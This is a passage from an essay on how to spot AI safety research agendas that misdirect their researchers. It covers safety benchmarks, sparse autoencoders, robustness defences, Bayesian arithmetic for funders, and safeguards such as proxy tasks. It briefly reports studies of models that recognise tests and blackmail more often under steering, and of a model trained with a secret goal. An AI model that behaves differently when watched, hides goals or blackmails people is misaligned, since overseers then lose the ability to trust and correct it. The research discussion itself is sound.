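The wording of a claim is a useful clue to the first sign. Google DeepMind's team contrasts two ways to report the same kind of finding about a model that recognises tests. One is that a latent is "causally meaningful" and seems to represent the model's awareness of being tested. The other is that adding a pattern to the model's activity makes it blackmail people more often. Someone who has never heard of latents can understand and check the second claim.

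Controls often take little computing. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each autoencoder. They used three kinds of control: one with the decoder fixed at random values, one with the encoder fixed at random values, and one with the decoder kept close to a random start. Training an ordinary autoencoder and all three controls would therefore take about 48 hours. The program that always answers "unsafe", which outscored five models on R-Judge, does not need to be run, because its score can be calculated from a formula.

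Ren and colleagues estimated training compute for 21 of their 26 chat models by multiplying 6 × parameters × training tokens. The rank correlation between compute and scores on MT-Bench, which tests whether answers suit people's preferences, was 79.8%, slightly higher than the correlation between capability and MT-Bench scores. Compute estimates alone would have predicted much of the ranking on this supposed measure of alignment.

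Some re-tests can start with the results a paper already reports. Gilmer and colleagues recommend looking for "hardness inversion", in which a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker. Suppose a network classifies 50% of images correctly against an attacker who can't see inside it and 60% against one who can. The second attacker could copy the first, so the 60% must come from a poor attack. This check takes minutes, but a defence can pass it and still be weak.

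Users ignoring the research is the sign that needs the most careful interpretation. Engineers had good reason to ignore much of the literature on trolley problems, but users may also ignore basic research because it is years from being useful. It is more worrying when researchers say their work is for a particular group today and nobody in that group wants it.

### Testing the signs on past cases

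The next table gives an early sign in each of the main cases and a rough date by which opinion or practice had begun to change. The dates involve judgement, especially for the older cases.

| Agenda | Early sign | Change of opinion or practice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess as a way to study thinking | Mid-1970s: progress meant winning tournaments | 1997: the race ended and McCarthy published his critique | About 20 years |
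| The imitation game | Early 1990s: fake typing errors helped a simple program win | By 1995, few researchers treated it as an immediate goal | A few years at most |
| Mathematics for a utility maximizer | 2016: most of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted it would help with deep learning | 2017: MIRI moved its main effort elsewhere, though others still defend the work | About 1 year |
| Defences against small perturbations | 2018: no convincing real case, and 18 defences weaker than reported | By 2026, much of the field had moved to language models | Up to 8 years |
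| Disentanglement without labels | 2018: reusing the best settings barely beat a random choice | 2019: a shift to weak supervision | About 1 year |
| Specialised detectors of unfamiliar inputs | 2021: a well-trained ordinary classifier did about as well | New detectors were still appearing in 2026 | 5 years so far |
| Trolley problems for cars | 2018: engineers largely saw them as a distraction | By 2022, some ethical work had moved to path planning | About 4 years |
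| RLHF as safety research | None clear | Undecided | None |
| Safety benchmarks | 2024: about half closely tracked capability | 2026: further audits, though many of the benchmarks remain in use | About 2 years |
| Sparse autoencoders | April 2024: Anthropic's researchers admitted that the loss wasn't their real objective | 2025: Google DeepMind made them a lower priority | About 1 year |

At least one sign was visible in nine of the ten cases. Researchers changed direction soon after the signs appeared in work on disentanglement and sparse autoencoders, where they already had something else to try, such as pairs of images or linear probes. They took longer in work on chess and small perturbations, where a public score kept improving. Ten cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a sign has more effect when an alternative is ready.

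Many of the signs could have been visible sooner, because most of the dates are when someone published a check. In 2014, Zachary Lipton and colleagues described how the F1 score rewards a program that always answers yes. R-Judge's designers used F1 as its main score ten years later, and Wang and colleagues worked out the consequences in 2026.

All eight signs indicate a lack of real success, so they can't detect harm caused by research that succeeds. RLHF, for example, beat a simple baseline, users wanted it, and it worked outside the laboratory. Critics object that it worked so well that it sped up the development of more powerful AI. A funder worried about this kind of harm would have to ask who else could use the results, and for what.

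The back-test also makes the list look better than it should, because the warning signs were drawn up after studying these same cases. By Zahar's standard, cases the list was designed to explain don't count as evidence for it. A fair test would apply the list to current agendas, record the results and check later which agendas had misdirected research.

### Good work that the signs would have flagged

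A funder checking for these warning signs in the mid-1970s could reasonably have found several in neural network research. Symbolic programs already worked on some problems, and no method for training networks with several layers was widely known. Backpropagation revived the field about ten years later. Neural machine translation would also have failed the comparison with a baseline for many years after 1997.

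Lakatos's method has produced a false alarm. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, applied it to research on why groups differ in average IQ scores. Urbach judged that the programme looking for environmental causes was degenerating compared with its hereditary rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported that later generations had scored much higher than their parents and grandparents, a gap that heredity couldn't explain. The environmental programme then overtook its rival.

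These examples show that an agenda can have several warning signs for a decade or more and still be right, though they don't show how often such false alarms occur.

### How much one sign should change a funder's mind

Suppose 30% of agendas misdirect their researchers, and that a particular sign appears in 80% of those and 30% of the rest. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Among 100 agendas:

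- 30 misdirect, and 24 of them show the sign;
- 70 do not, and 21 of them show the sign.

The sign therefore appears in 45 agendas, and the probability that one of these is misdirecting is

24/(24 + 21) = 0.53.

The sign substantially raises the probability that an agenda is misdirecting, from 0.30 to 0.53. But a funder who closed all 45 agendas that show the sign would close 21 good ones.

Adding a cheap test identifies misdirecting agendas much more reliably than the sign alone. Suppose the test costs $50,000, and that 80% of misdirecting agendas fail it but only 10% of good ones do. Testing all 45 agendas would cost $2.25 million. About 19 misdirecting agendas and 2 good ones would fail, so an agenda that shows the sign and fails the test has a 0.90 probability of being misdirecting. If each agenda had $1 million left to spend, stopping the 19 would free about $19 million for other work.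 About 5 misdirecting agendas would pass the test and continue.

Looking for many signs at once creates a different problem. If each of the eight signs appears independently in 30% of good agendas, the chance that a good agenda shows at least one is

1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.94.

A critic who searches the whole list will nearly always find at least one warning sign. Two particular signs together are more informative, and would raise the probability of misdirection to 0.75 if they were independent. They often aren't, because an agenda that shows progress only on its own metric is also likely to have few outside users. The second sign therefore adds less evidence than it would if the two were independent.

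### Proposed safeguards and the evidence for them

The safeguards below are all plausible, but there is little evidence that they prevent misdirection. That evidence consists mostly of case histories, and no controlled comparison shows that groups using these safeguards make faster progress.

Gilmer and colleagues want security researchers to describe at least one convincing real-world scenario for each set of rules they study, including what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and whether the defender can respond. Writing this down can expose hidden assumptions. In one of their examples, an attacker plays a harmless-sounding recording that makes a home voice assistant unlock a door. The recording needs to sound harmless only if somebody is in the room and the assistant doesn't announce what it is doing; otherwise, the attacker could use any sound.

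Describing an attack scenario takes a few days and would have raised doubts about many papers on small perturbations. But a researcher can invent a scenario to justify work they have already decided to do, so a reviewer should ask whether the attacker has an easier option.

Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. Later benchmarks, including PropensityBench and XL-SafetyBench, have done something similar. A correlation based on only a few models can be badly wrong. Among the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, specificity on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on the MMLU exam, but this fell to 0.16 with 20 models. Benchmark reports should also give the number of models and how much the correlation changes when any one developer's models are left out.

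Google DeepMind's team recommends a fixed period for exploration, followed by a proxy task. Its procedure for curiosity-driven projects is:

1. Choose a setting that resembles future AI systems in some important way.
2. Set a time limit in advance. The team aims for two weeks.
3. Explore freely, but stop every few days to ask what the main idea is.
4. At the deadline, preferably with someone from outside the project, look for an objective task that tests the idea.
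5. If there isn't one, drop the project or extend it once, with another limit.

The researchers may choose the task after they have had the idea, as long as the task could show them to be wrong.

The evidence is the team's own experience, mainly its slow progress in 2024 when it judged autoencoders by reconstruction error. The team had no comparison group, and newer models also gave it better problems to study. A commenter on the team's proposal argued the opposite, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. The team concedes that undirected work may produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to continue it. It also accepts that some work, such as developing new model designs, needs more than two weeks. The two-week limit seems sensible for experiments that take hours, but it would be a poor way to judge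 a mathematician who needs a year to find out whether a proof works.

Researchers can also write down in advance what result would make them stop. Wang and colleagues did this while studying whether models' R-Judge scores were related to their avoidance of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios. The correlation fell from 0.41 among 18 models to 0.23 among 25, which was below the threshold at which they had planned to stop. They ran no more of the benchmarks they were auditing, but they wrote a new plan with an updated prediction and added 17 models to other parts of the study. They reported this openly and described their analyses as exploratory. This suggests that a stopping rule can limit a project without ending it, and that curious researchers will find reasons to continue. A funder who wants a firm rule should keep a dated copy and decide who may change it.

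Funding a rival framing is the most expensive safeguard because it requires people as well as tests. The best support for it is historical. Lakatos argued that the 1887 Michelson–Morley experiment became strong evidence against the ether only because Einstein's programme could explain it and also predicted much else. Feyerabend agreed that science needs some people to persist with a theory while others develop alternatives. A rival group also has a motive to run the baselines and controls that an agenda's supporters might put off. But the rival may be worse, as Urbach's comparison shows, and an agenda that loses to its rival for ten years may still be right.

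### When the proxy task is the problem

Several of these safeguards depend on a proxy task, which can mislead people in both directions.

One warning sign is that a test problem can be much easier than the real problem it represents. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a secret goal and challenged other teams to find it. Google DeepMind's team admires the experiment but points out that the teams searching for the goal had access to training data in which a small share of the documents were obviously suspicious. Some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. A goal that a model acquired by accident might leave no such documents, so success in the experiment is weak evidence that the same methods would find one.

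Researchers can also end up optimizing for the wrong measure. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it didn't suspect a test. Several of the patterns they tried stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. If they had chosen the pattern that produced the most blackmail, they might have picked one that made the model behave worse for some other reason. They needed to aim at suppressing the suspicion and only measure the rate of misbehaviour.

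A good idea can fail because the only available test is unusual. In the 1930s physicists tested Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, a form of radioactivity, on radium E, the only substance that suited their experiments. The results didn't match the simple theory. Lakatos quotes two later physicists who called this "an unfair test" that greatly slowed the theory's early progress. Radium E turned out to be a very special case, and the theory is now known for its accuracy.

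Safety researchers face a similar risk because they have to test methods for future AI on present models. Before starting a task, Google DeepMind's team asks whether success would really make it more confident about the larger aim. It would also help to ask whether failure would make it less confident. When the available tasks are very poor, the team usually prefers to wait for better ones. When they are good enough to use, a second task on a different model is a useful check before anyone gives up. A team that studies language models can usually download another one the same day, whereas Fermi's supporters had to wait until physicists could make other radioactive sources in quantity.
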